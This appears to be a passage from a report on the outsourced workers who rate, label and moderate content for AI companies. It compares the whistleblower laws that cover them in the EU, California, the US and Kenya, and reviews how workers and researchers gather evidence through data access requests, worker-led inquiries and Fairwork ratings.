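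Reliability also depends on how close an employee is to the decisions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* describes a study in which employees' ratings of their companies fell by 0.20 standard deviations during financial misconduct. The drop was concentrated among older employees, those in the same state as the headquarters and those more likely to be managers. The researchers think these employees knew more about the misconduct, while others may have learned of it only from the news. Outsourced raters are further from the client's decisions than almost anyone on its payroll. They know their guidelines better than most of the client's own staff, but that knowledge wouldn't help them detect fraud or a reckless decision to release a model.

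### The most useful checks

The best way to check what a document says is usually to ask the client to confirm the exact wording. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company confirms 30% of true claims and 1% of false ones. A confirmation would raise a 50% chance that the claim is true to about 97%, much more than another worker's account would in the earlier example. A denial or silence would lower it only to about 41%, because companies often deny or ignore true claims. A vague question doesn't work as a check, because the company can answer it without confirming anything.

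If the client won't answer, the next best evidence is a second copy from someone unconnected with the first source. The copy should be dated and ideally name the client and whoever wrote the rules. If the file is editable, its version history would show who changed what.

An interviewer can check an observation by asking each worker separately whether they saw it themselves, on which project and when. Accounts from workers in different offices who have never shared a chat channel are stronger evidence than accounts from a larger group on one team. Open questions are better, because a worker who hears "Did you see naked people?" learns what the interviewer wants. Finding out how common something is requires a random sample of tasks, which usually only the vendor, the client or a regulator can draw.

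Checking a claim about effects requires tests of the chatbot from before and after the change, which outsiders can run only if they started before the rule leaked. More interviews don't help much with these claims. For a claim about motive, the best evidence is a record from before the dispute, such as an earlier complaint from Meta about Sama's standards.

The cheapest check is to read the original report, and it would have been enough to catch the error about 1,100 witnesses.

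## Which data workers whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws forbid companies from punishing people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. Each law specifies who it covers, what they may report, who may receive the report, and what happens if the company retaliates. A report is a protected disclosure only if the worker, the subject and the recipient all qualify, so even a worker who can document something alarming has to work out whether reporting it is safe.

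To compare the laws, suppose a client loosens its guidelines on medical content, so that workers must now accept advice on drug doses that carries no warning about side effects. One worker has both versions of the guidelines and thinks users could be seriously harmed. The worker can prove that the guidelines changed but can't see whether the product did. The worker may still be protected, because these laws generally require reasonable grounds rather than proof.

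### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that member countries must write into their own laws. It covers employees, self-employed people, and "any persons working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers". The last group includes someone who moderates Facebook for an outsourcing firm, and a freelance rater counts as self-employed. Former workers and job applicants can also qualify.

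The wrongdoing can be at any organisation the worker deals with through the job. This matters for data workers, who usually work for a vendor but may learn of wrongdoing by the vendor's client. A law limited to the worker's own employer would not cover most of what they have disclosed about Meta and OpenAI.

The Directive is narrower about what people can report. It covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, consumer protection and personal data, as well as conduct that defeats the purpose of those rules. A moderator in Dublin could report a client that unlawfully shares users' recordings. But the list leaves out labour law. The Council of the European Union noted in 2019 that the compromise text did not include the protection of workers. Reports of unpaid training or poor counselling are therefore not covered unless a country has chosen to include them in its own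 law.

Workers can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but they only have to open it to their own workers, so a client can leave out a vendor's staff. Reports made through the vendor's own channel go to managers who may know little about the client's decisions and who depend on the client's business.

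Talking to the press is riskier. The Directive protects people who go public after an authority has failed to act in time, usually within three months. They can go public first if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach or couldn't protect them from retaliation. Otherwise, a worker who calls a reporter first has to rely on national laws about the press.

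The Directive gives strong protection to workers who qualify. It bans companies from retaliating by letting a temporary contract lapse, ending a contract for services early, or blacklisting someone, all of which data workers have reason to fear. Once a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the company has to prove that it had good reasons. In the retaliation disputes described earlier, outsiders mostly couldn't establish the company's motive, and under this rule that uncertainty would count against the company.

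The Directive also extends its protection, "where relevant", to the organisations that whistleblowers work for. In principle, this could help a vendor that loses a contract because one of its workers reported the client, which would weaken a manager's argument that everyone will lose their jobs if somebody talks. But few vendors would want to sue a client they hope to work for again.

Workers who follow the Directive's rules when they report aren't liable for violating an NDA or disclosing trade secrets, provided they reasonably believed they had to disclose the information to reveal a breach. They also aren't liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. Companies can't remove these rights by contract, even with an arbitration clause.

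These protections depend on how each country applies them. All member countries had adopted laws by July 2025, according to a guide for potential whistleblowers by Santeri Koivula and Koch. But a 2024 European Commission report found that several needed improvement, including in their protection against retaliation.

Koivula and Koch also write that the Directive covers people outside the EU only if they have an EU employment contract. The Directive's list of covered people has no such condition, and a labeller in Nairobi whose employer supplies an Irish company would seem to fit it. Their reading is still realistic, because a European court can't easily make a Kenyan vendor rehire someone.

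### What Article 87 of the AI Act added

The AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act, in a provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission said that protection against retaliation would not automatically cover such reports until 2 August 2026. Before that date, to be protected, a worker had to connect a concern about AI to an area the Directive already covered, such as data protection. The date has now passed, though Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might be slow to update their own laws.

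Article 87 doesn't make every unsafe guideline reportable. In Koivula and Koch's example of a report that would qualify, an employee says that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, which would violate Article 55. The Act has no similar article on how strictly raters must mark medical advice.

The worker with the dosage guidelines would have to argue that the guidelines undermine one of the developer's duties, such as the duty to reduce systemic risks, or rely on consumer protection or product safety law. A worker who was reasonably mistaken about this would still be protected, but can't know in advance what a court will find reasonable.

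### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates developers of the most powerful models. Its whistleblower chapter defines a "covered employee" as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This definition leaves out freelancers and vendors' employees.

The omission of contractors was deliberate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that the bill was rewritten between 2 and 5 September, less than a month before the governor signed it. Earlier drafts had covered contractors, board members and all employees.

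A few data workers could still qualify. xAI employs many of its tutors directly, and a tutor in California who tests whether Grok will help someone build a weapon might be "responsible for assessing" the relevant risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the definition could cover a large share of a developer's staff or only part of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. LawAI also thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period could argue that they are an employee, but that argument wouldn't help someone who moves between three platforms in a month.

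SB 53 would give little protection even to a covered employee who reported the dosage guidelines. Apart from reports of violations of the law itself, it protects only reports of catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Bad advice that poisoned 200 people in 200 separate conversations would not qualify, because there would be no single incident and the model would have done none of these things.

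A covered employee can, however, report a catastrophic risk before anyone gets hurt, because a risk is by definition something that may happen in the future. San Francisco Public Press therefore overstates the law's limits when it marks reports made before harm occurs as unprotected. The main problem is the high threshold for a risk to count as catastrophic.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but it doesn't protect reports to journalists. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues. But LawAI points out that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation,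 which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

Employees whom SB 53 leaves out can still use Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. This older law protects any employee, at a vendor or a developer, who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 gave developers new legal duties, so there are now more violations that employees can report under Section 1102.5. The section would probably protect a GlobalLogic employee who reported evidence that a client had lied about how it manages catastrophic risk.

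The older law doesn't cover independent contractors or dangers that break no law. According to LawAI, New York's whistleblower law covers both.

SB 53 may not last, because federal law could override it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that a Senate draft would override them too. General labour laws like Section 1102.5 would probably survive, since they aren't about AI.

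### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect many more data workers in the United States. Its definition of a "covered individual" includes current and former employees and independent contractors, so companies couldn't avoid the law just by calling their raters freelancers. The bill would also ban discrimination in a contractor's terms of work.

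Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared the bill with SB 53 for the blog OnLabor, points out that it isn't limited to AI developers, so it would apply to vendors. It also covers more kinds of reports than SB 53 does, including reports of security flaws that could let someone steal a model, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to deal properly with a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security. The dosage guidelines could meet that standard if the worker had good reason to expect serious harm.

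The bill would protect workers who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member of Congress or someone inside the company, but not those who go to the press. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to protect public disclosure when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent. It also wants an explicit ban on NDAs that discourage reporting, and court orders that stop retaliation early.

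None of this is law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee the same day. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, shows no later action and only one cosponsor among the committee's 23 members. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (August 2026), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch were still urging Congress to expand the "current proposals". There is no sign that either chamber has passed the bill since, so American data workers shouldn't rely on it.

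### Securities rules and the Siri reviewer's complaint

Some older American rules limit NDAs regardless of the worker's contract. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws that protect investors, forbids companies from obstructing anyone who wants to report to it. An NDA with no exception for such reports can break this rule even if the company never enforces the agreement.

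Thomas Le Bonniec, who later criticised Surge AI's safety guidance, tried to use the rule against Apple. He had reviewed Siri recordings for GlobeTech, an Apple subcontractor, and heard people discuss bank account numbers, health problems and sexual preferences. The NDA had no exceptions, and sharing confidential information "outside of work" could lead to "monetary damages". "I thought I may end up broke for the rest of my life," he told Bloomberg in an article that Fortune republished.

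Le Bonniec went public anyway. Le Bonniec filed a complaint with the SEC in 2020, after the job had ended, and it became public in April 2023. It accuses GlobeTech and Apple of impeding reports. Le Bonniec argues that Apple should be held responsible for its subcontractor's NDA, since the reviewers had designated email addresses and worked only on Apple's products. If the SEC accepted this argument, public companies would have to check the NDAs their vendors use. Apple declined to comment, and Bloomberg reported no decision by the SEC.

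The SEC brought 17 enforcement actions over such agreements between 2015 and April 2023. The penalties were modest, with the contractor KBR paying $130,000 and the cash-management firm Brink's paying $400,000. Both companies also had to change their agreements, which may have helped their workers more than the fines did.

The rule protects only communication with the SEC, so a report needs some connection to securities law. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI employees made that connection in 2024 by arguing that a company that breaks its public safety commitments misleads its investors. A rater could try the same argument if a client had promised investors or the public that its chatbot gives safe medical advice, but the argument would fail without such a promise.

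### Trade secrets

A client might claim that its guidelines are trade secrets. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person is not liable under trade secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This immunity applies to any individual, including a contractor.

The immunity covers reports to federal, state or local officials in the United States, but not to foreign officials such as Kenya's data protection commissioner. Wilson and colleagues stress that it doesn't cover reports to the media either. It also doesn't stop a vendor from cutting off a rater's work, which is the more likely punishment.

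### Employees, contractors and platform workers

The US National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees' right to discuss their working conditions, also limits NDAs. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections* cites a National Labor Relations Board ruling that McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, broke the law by offering departing staff severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses.

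The Act is poorly suited to protecting the report about dosage guidelines, because criticism of a company's product may lose protection if it is unrelated to working conditions. A rater would have a stronger claim if they complained that deadlines left no time to check the doses. Ed Stackhouse made a similar complaint when he linked short deadlines to the danger of Bard's answers.

Independent contractors can't use the Act. A platform rater would first have to prove that the platform controls their work closely enough to make them an employee. OnLabor reported on 24 November 2026 that the US Labor Department had finalised a new rule on independent contractors. But that rule applies to federal wage law, and the labour board has its own test.

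The EU has made it easier for platform workers to be recognized as employees. Under its Platform Work Directive, courts must presume that someone is an employee if the facts show that the platform controls and directs their work. The platform then has to prove otherwise. The rule applies to online work done in the EU, even if the platform is based elsewhere. Member countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

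The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers freelancers as well as employees. The Platform Work Directive mainly helps freelancers with complaints about pay, hours and dismissal, which the older directive leaves out. It also requires platforms to give workers a way to contact each other privately, which should make it harder to isolate people who complain. But workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed its own law, so the December deadline doesn't guarantee that every platform worker has these rights yet.

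Kenya's parliament has considered several general whistleblower bills, but the protections most relevant to data workers are in older statutes. Under the Employment Act of 2007, an employee's complaint against their employer isn't a fair reason for dismissal unless the complaint was irresponsible and unfounded. A court can order reinstatement or award up to 12 months' pay. This protection fits a complaint about a vendor's working conditions better than one about a client's guidelines.

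Kenya's Access to Information Act of 2016 may be more useful. It forbids punishing someone, in employment or under a contract, for disclosing confidential information in the public interest, so it is broad enough to include freelancers. However, the Act is mainly about access to records, and it is uncertain how a Kenyan court would apply it to a foreign client's instructions.

### The same report from four workers

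The table applies the main laws to four invented workers who all report the dosage guidelines. The column on the federal bill assumes that Congress has passed it.

| Worker | EU Whistleblower Directive | SB 53's special protection | US federal bill | Other law that may help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of a Nairobi vendor | Probably no | No | Probably no | Kenyan employment and information law |
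| Freelance rater in the US | No | No | Yes, if the danger is serious and specific | State law, especially New York's |
| Moderator employed by a Dublin subcontractor | Yes, if the change may breach a listed EU law | No | Probably no | Irish law on protected disclosures |
| Platform worker in the Philippines | Probably no | No | Probably no | Little beyond the US limits on NDAs |

The moderator in Dublin has the best protection by far. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, so they don't have to find a specific EU law that the guidelines break. They can report to the subcontractor or an outside authority. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had not yet designated an authority for AI, but the Protected Disclosures Commissioner could take such reports. If the subcontractor dismissed the moderator for reporting, it could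 owe them up to five years' pay.

The freelance rater's rights depend heavily on where they live. In New York, the law would protect them for reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health, although they would normally have to try to alert the company before going to a public agency. A rater in California doing the same tasks for the same platform has no comparable protection, because Section 1102.5 only covers employees. The SEC rule and the trade secret immunity might protect this rater from a lawsuit, but neither would restore their lost work.

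A data worker employed in Nairobi can report to a Kenyan authority and challenge a dismissal in court. But the client's decision was probably made in California or Dublin, and a Kenyan regulator may have no power over how a chatbot answers medical questions. The worker is better protected when the report concerns personal data, because Kenya has a data protection law and a commissioner who can investigate.

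The platform worker in the Philippines is in the weakest position. American courts presume that federal laws apply only inside the United States unless Congress clearly intended otherwise, so even the bill's broad definition of a contractor probably wouldn't help. If the worker sent the guidelines to an American regulator and the platform then stopped offering tasks, the worker would have to persuade a Philippine court that they were an employee, or find a foreign court willing to hear the case.

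All four workers have the same two documents and the same reason for concern, so the differences in their protection aren't due to how credible or serious their reports are.

### Whether to protect all of them

The best argument for wider coverage is that a worker's contract doesn't determine what they see. San Francisco Public Press notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. An expert group that California's governor had asked for advice recommended covering employees, contractors and third parties. American laws for aviation, railways and motor vehicles already protect contractors who report safety problems.

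Wider coverage would also remove a bad incentive to outsource. If the law protects only employees, a company can reduce the number of people who can safely report on it by outsourcing more work. The public can lose information this way even if the company outsources for other reasons.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the law unfairly. Gandhi also said that developers worry about their trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes. These concerns are reasonable. A contractor who expects to lose a project might file a weak report to gain protection, and courts would find it hard to tell whether the loss was retaliation, because projects often end for ordinary reasons.

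Regulators could probably handle the number of reports. About 30,000 people work for Mercor in a given week. If one in a thousand filed a report over a year, regulators would receive 30. At one in a hundred, they would receive 300, many of them about the same few projects. Regulators would need staff to sort the reports, but duplicates from separate teams could be useful evidence.

Trade secrets are a stronger argument against protecting leaks to the press than against protecting reports to officials. Wilson and colleagues point out that revealing a secret does little commercial harm unless it reaches someone who can copy it, and that there are few known cases of whistleblowers revealing one. The small number of known cases is weak evidence, since companies might keep such cases quiet. Many of those who argue for broader laws work together. Karl Koch, for example, founded AIWI and helped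 write three of the publications cited here. Agreement among these advocates therefore counts for less than it would if they had reached their views separately, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

Another argument for narrow coverage, which LawAI mentions, is that people responsible for safety are best placed to judge a risk. A rater who sees one set of guidelines may not know that another team later filters out dangerous doses. But a report only has to give an investigator a reason to look, and the investigator can ask the client about the filter. A safety employee who knows about the filter may also be unaware that the guidelines changed.

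Giving all these workers a remedy they can use is harder. US investigators spent nearly four years on a Boeing whistleblower's complaint, according to Wilson and colleagues. A rater whose projects last a few weeks can't wait that long, and reinstatement means little once the project has ended. Lost earnings are also hard to calculate for someone with no guaranteed hours, though a court could use their average pay over the previous months.

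Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by regulating the client, which American or European courts can often reach even when they can't reach the vendor. They could forbid AI developers to buy data work under NDAs that block reports to regulators, and make developers liable if they press a vendor to punish a worker for reporting. Le Bonniec's complaint against Apple relies on similar reasoning. The worker in the Philippines would then have an NDA that clearly allows reports to regulators, and could sue a company that has money, but would still need a lawyer in another country.

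A sensible law would protect every data worker who reports to a regulator, and set stricter conditions for going public, as the EU does. It should also cover reports of serious dangers that break no law, because few laws address what a rater must reject.

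## Evidence that workers and researchers collect themselves

Whistleblower laws help workers who already have something to report, but many data workers don't have a copy of their own contract, so they can't prove what a vendor promised them or check what their NDA forbids. Since 2023, some have obtained copies of these documents by legal means, studied their own workplaces, or given evidence to researchers who rate vendors.

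### Five moderators ask for their files

*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes how five former moderators used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to demand the personal data their old employers held about them. Three moderators in Kenya sent these data access requests to Teleperformance, which had taken over Majorel's business, and two in Nigeria sent them to Sama.

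Under the GDPR, an organisation must answer such a request within a month, or three months if the case is complex. The law can protect people outside Europe because it covers data processing connected with the activities of an office in the EU, wherever the processing happens. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama had offices in the Netherlands. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that the GDPR applies whenever an organisation moves personal data into or out of the EU. Their reading is broader than the law's text, and a vendor could reply that only its Kenyan subsidiary handles Kenyan staff records.

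Both companies at first claimed that Kenyan law applied instead of European law. After the moderators pointed to the companies' European operations, both sent at least some data. This was a practical success, but it doesn't settle which law applies, since a company may find it easier to send a few files than to argue. Kenya's Data Protection Act also gives people a right to see their data, so workers there have a second option.

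The project had six steps:

1. The moderators looked up each company's privacy policy, data protection officer and procedure for requests.
2. They recorded the process and made tutorials for other workers.
3. They listed the data they knew the company had collected about them at work.
4. With help from PersonalData.IO, a Swiss data rights organisation, they wrote the requests. They asked whether the company held data about them, and then for specific kinds of data.
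5. When data was missing, they followed up as many as three times.
6. Each moderator went through the files with a sociologist and chose what to share, and the group compared the results with their own experience.

The list in step 3 is useful because a worker who remembers getting performance scores can object when none arrive.

The exchanges lasted from November 2024 to March 2025. Sama let the moderators email its data protection officer. Teleperformance made them use an online form linked to a no-reply address, and sent one moderator a broken link. Tighanimine and colleagues doubt that workers without legal support would have got past these obstacles.

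| Moderator | Vendor | Main documents received | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teleperformance | Appointment letter | NDA, payslips |
| 2 | Teleperformance | Data retention policy and a data collection form | Contract, NDA, payslips |
| 3 | Teleperformance | Contract, offer letter | NDA, payslips |
| 4 | Sama | Contract, NDA, background checks | A performance rating, some payslips |
| 5 | Sama | Contract, NDA, training records | Offer letter, some background checks |

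Teleperformance sent the three moderators a link to their payslips, but two no longer had a login and the third couldn't download the files. It told one moderator that it keeps employment data for five years, as Kenyan law requires. It told another that it had deleted performance reviews, attendance records, camera footage and browsing history, which it keeps for only 12 or 20 months after deactivating a worker's account. Workers who want those records therefore have to ask early, perhaps while they still depend on the vendor for work.

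### What the contracts and NDAs contained

Teleperformance hired one moderator as a Swahili customer service representative and said the job would be translation, but it turned out to be moderating content and training new colleagues. Another customer service representative worked in a call centre for companies such as the retailer Zalando and also moderated content. Sama used the title "Content Moderator" in an offer letter and a contract extension but not in the main contract.

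None of the documents properly described the work. Teleperformance's contracts referred to a job description that the company didn't send, and let managers change the duties. Sama's contracts didn't mention tasks. A separate document for one of its moderators included phrases like "assist our community" but never used the words "content moderation" or warned of traumatic material. A moderator who later seeks treatment or compensation may have trouble proving what the job involved, and a researcher who counts moderators by job title would miss some of them.

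Other terms made it risky to complain. Sama renewed one moderator's contract twice for a year each, then for a week, then for three months. Both vendors offered bonuses of up to 20% of monthly pay for meeting targets that the contracts didn't specify.

Sama's NDA treats information about employees and anything related to the company's operations as confidential. Tighanimine and colleagues conclude that this stops workers from discussing their hours, tasks and performance standards. The duty lasts for five years after the contract ends, so someone who left when Sama gave up moderation in March 2023 would be bound until March 2028. Sama can seek money as well as a court order to stop a worker from talking. The first copy Sama sent to one moderator lacked the page with both clauses, and Sama sent the full NDA only after a second request.

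### What a sample of five can establish

The documents came from the companies, so they are strong evidence of the terms these moderators worked under. Vendors usually write contracts from templates, so one moderator's contract is also decent evidence of the terms for colleagues hired for the same job at the same time.

The study can't show how common such terms are at other vendors. Even if four contracts drawn at random from a large pool all had vague duties, the true share of vague contracts could be as low as 47%, at the 95% confidence level, and these contracts weren't drawn at random. All five moderators had already spoken publicly about their work and had expert help, so the results don't indicate how a vendor would treat a current worker who asked alone.

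Tighanimine and colleagues call the missing Teleperformance contract a violation of the GDPR. A regulator might agree, but would first have to decide that the law applied and that the company still had the contract.

### The Data Workers' Inquiry

The Data Workers' Inquiry pays data workers to investigate their own workplaces and publish what they find. Researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and two institutions in Berlin organise it. Between 2023 and 2025, the project involved 25 workers from ten countries and produced 21 published works, including reports, comics, podcasts and films (Miceli, Dinika et al., *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*).

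The organisers adapted a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880, cutting its 100 questions to 20, but this didn't help much. According to Salim Wagner in *Rethinking the Inquiry*, one worker found it pointless to ask colleagues about pay because they all earned roughly the same. Workers now choose their own questions, get training in research methods and interview their colleagues. They earn €1,750 to €2,450 for 50 to 70 hours of work (€35 an hour), which is several months' pay for many data workers.

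Local lawyers check each work before publication, and workers decide whether to use their names. Nearly a third have stayed anonymous. Three moderators in Germany named their employer, Telus, and its client, Meta, in a podcast despite their NDAs. They used pseudonyms and distorted their voices, and they spoke German because their accents in English might have identified them. Oskarina Fuentes, the Venezuelan labeller in Medellín, published under her own name but did not name the platforms.

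Botlhokwa Ranta, a former moderator at Sama, interviewed migrant women there about sexual violence and their dependence on work visas. Revisiting these stories was traumatic for Ranta, and the organisers brought in a therapist. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli wishes they had done so earlier. Ranta also learned that former Sama workers were stranded in Nairobi, and used money from a fundraiser to help 11 women get home. Other workers have investigated the closure of Remotasks accounts in Africa and Amazon's practice of paying some platform workers in gift cards.

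Data Workers' Inquiry's *Our Methodology* explains that the project recruits only people who already belong to a union, works council or similar group, so the works can't show how common a problem is. The organisers are openly committed to fighting exploitation, and workers may guess what the organisers hope to hear. But one participant argued for free-market policies and against socialism, so the organisers evidently don't require agreement. The legal review is a limited check on accuracy, because a lawyer worried about defamation will ask for some evidence but won't interview the witnesses again.

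### Fairwork's ratings

Fairwork gives a vendor up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Its researchers study public documents, ask managers for proof of their policies and interview workers. They then show the vendor a provisional score, and the vendor can send more evidence or change its practices before they publish the final score.

Sama invited Fairwork to assess it, and the researchers at first found nothing that earned a point. After Sama supplied more evidence and made 24 changes or commitments, Fairwork (2023) gave it 5 out of 10. Two years later, Fairwork (2025) gave it 3.

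Sama had earned some of its points in 2023 with promises, whereas the new assessment counted only policies and improvements already in place, so the lower score doesn't mean that conditions got worse. Sama had made 24 commitments, seven of which the researchers couldn't confirm it had kept. It lost the point for a living wage because its calculation of food costs left out workers' dependents, and another because its casual workers lacked paid leave and health insurance. Some things had improved, such as contracts, which now lasted as long as the projects they were for.

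Sama agreed to the second assessment but refused to let the researchers visit its offices or survey all its staff. They instead found 32 workers through unions, other contacts and social media. Fairwork acknowledges that a missing point may only mean that it lacked the evidence to award one. A vendor that hides good conditions can therefore get the same score as one with bad conditions.

Other vendors have cooperated more. Fairwork (2025) gave Appen's Philippine office 4 out of 10 after a company-wide survey and 14 interviews. Humans in the Loop put the researchers in touch with its subcontractors and received a 6. The scores probably depend on a vendor's openness as well as its working conditions, although three vendors are too few to show that cooperation raises scores, and a vendor that treats people well has less reason to refuse to cooperate.

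The advantage of cooperation is that it can change a vendor's rules. During the second assessment, Sama removed wording from its contract templates that permitted extra hours without extra pay. The contracts the moderators recovered contain a similar clause, so there is evidence from two separate investigations that Sama used such terms. Sama also promised that complaints would not affect contract renewals, but it is now liquidating, so nobody is likely to find out whether it would have kept that promise.

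### Unions and associations

Researchers can reach workers much more easily through organisations that workers already trust. Moderators formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023 after problems at Sama, which the union's organiser recounts in a documentary (Mathenge, in *Data Workers Organizing*). The union helped run the data access project, and five of its members co-authored the study.

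Kenya's Data Labelers Association started as a group of ten data workers who wanted to found a union. This proved difficult in Kenya, so they launched an association in early 2025 instead. Arets's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* explains that the founders had trained thousands of labellers and still had their contact details. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* reports that 339 people joined in the first week. By June 2026 the association had 1,100 members. Its vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, says most of them keep their membership secret because they fear the platforms.

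The association wants to find out who data labellers are. Its president, Joan Kinyua, described this in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) as filling a "knowledge gap". For WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), the association helped survey Kenyan data workers during the layoffs at Sama. Two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover living and work costs by the survey's standard. Nine in ten respondents worried about their future, though the timing probably increased that share, as WageIndicator points out. The survey was also small. It was completed by 57 people, roughly half of them women, so each woman's answer shifts the women's results by three or four percentage points. Like the American survey by Communications Workers of America, the Kenyan survey relied on volunteers.

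*Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (Brown University, 2026) describes a map that links companies to data workers, using existing databases, news reports and some new data. The map's creator, Cunyan Ma, says that most knowledge of data workers comes from anecdotal reports. A map can make those reports easier to find and compare, but combining them doesn't fill their gaps. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026), published on 2 December 2026, reports on Data Workers United, a new initiative to connect workers' groups around the world. These groups could produce more comparable figures if they asked the same questions in several countries.

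Taking part in research can also hurt workers. In October, the Data Labelers Association and a project in Edinburgh launched guidelines for researchers and journalists. ISOC LIVE's *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026) describes them as a response to recurring harms to workers who take part in studies and media investigations.

### How these methods compare with leaks

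| Method | Legality | Risk to the worker | Depth | Can others repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak to the press | Often breaks an NDA | High if the vendor identifies the source | Can include guidelines, prompts and model outputs | Rarely, because it depends on a particular source |
| Data access request | A legal right, but untested for these workers outside Europe | The vendor knows who asked | One person's contract and work records | Yes, with the published template |
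| Data Workers' Inquiry | Lawyers review it, but NDAs may still apply | Retaliation and renewed trauma | Detailed accounts of one workplace | The method, but not the same interviews |
| Fairwork rating | The vendor agrees to take part | Lower, if interviews stay confidential | Vendor policies and workers' accounts | Yes, but much less well if the vendor refuses access |
| Association survey | Depends on what the NDA covers | Lower, if answers are anonymous | A few facts about many people | Yes, if the association can reach similar workers |

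A document obtained lawfully isn't always safe to publish. The moderators had a strong claim to their own contracts, but Tighanimine and colleagues warn that workers who use such documents may need a lawyer because of their NDAs. A leak can be safer in one respect, because a reporter can protect a source's name, while people who request their own file have to identify themselves.

A leak is also more likely to reveal how a company wants its model to behave. Data access requests cover personal data, so a rater could ask for their contract and scores but usually not for the guidelines or the chatbot answers they rated. Fairwork assesses employers, and the associations mostly ask about pay and health. Some films from the Data Workers' Inquiry connect poor training with poor data, but they don't measure the effect on a model.

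Workers who pose as chatbots are an exception. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), Michael Geoffrey Asia, now the association's secretary general, describes exchanging sexual messages with lonely people as the human behind AI sex bots. Two workers in France made a comic for the Inquiry about acting as human chatbots for Scale AI. Their testimony reveals human work that outsiders could easily miss when testing the product, because they might mistake a person's replies for a model's.

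Data access requests might also help show whether deadlines make training data worse. If a group of raters obtained their own accuracy scores and task times, they could compare results under different time limits. Vendors would still control how the scores were calculated, and the raters would need to ask before the records were deleted.

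## Reporting channels that could serve oversight

The worker in the comparison of laws has two versions of a client's guidelines, thinks the looser rules on drug doses could harm users, and needs somewhere to report this. A useful channel would have to accept reports from someone hired by a vendor, keep their name from that vendor, and get an answer from the client. Each existing channel does only some of this.

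### The EU's whistleblower tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people "professionally connected" to the developers of such models can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the office ask them questions without learning who they are.

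eucrim lists contractors among the intended users, and "professionally connected" seems broad enough to include a vendor's rater in Nairobi. The choice of languages suits someone who writes in English or Spanish better than someone who writes only in Swahili or Tagalog. It is less certain that the office would act on the dosage guidelines, which may not break the AI Act at all.

Workers could also pick the wrong form. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* requires a name and contact details, and it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of developers of general-purpose models. The Commission doesn't say on either page how many reports it has received, so it's unclear whether any data worker has used either form.

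### What AI companies offer vendors' workers

The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) compares the reporting policies of eight AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, scored each feature out of 10. Two of the features matter most to a vendor's workers:

| Company | Who the policy covers | How easily those people can find it |
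|---|---|---|
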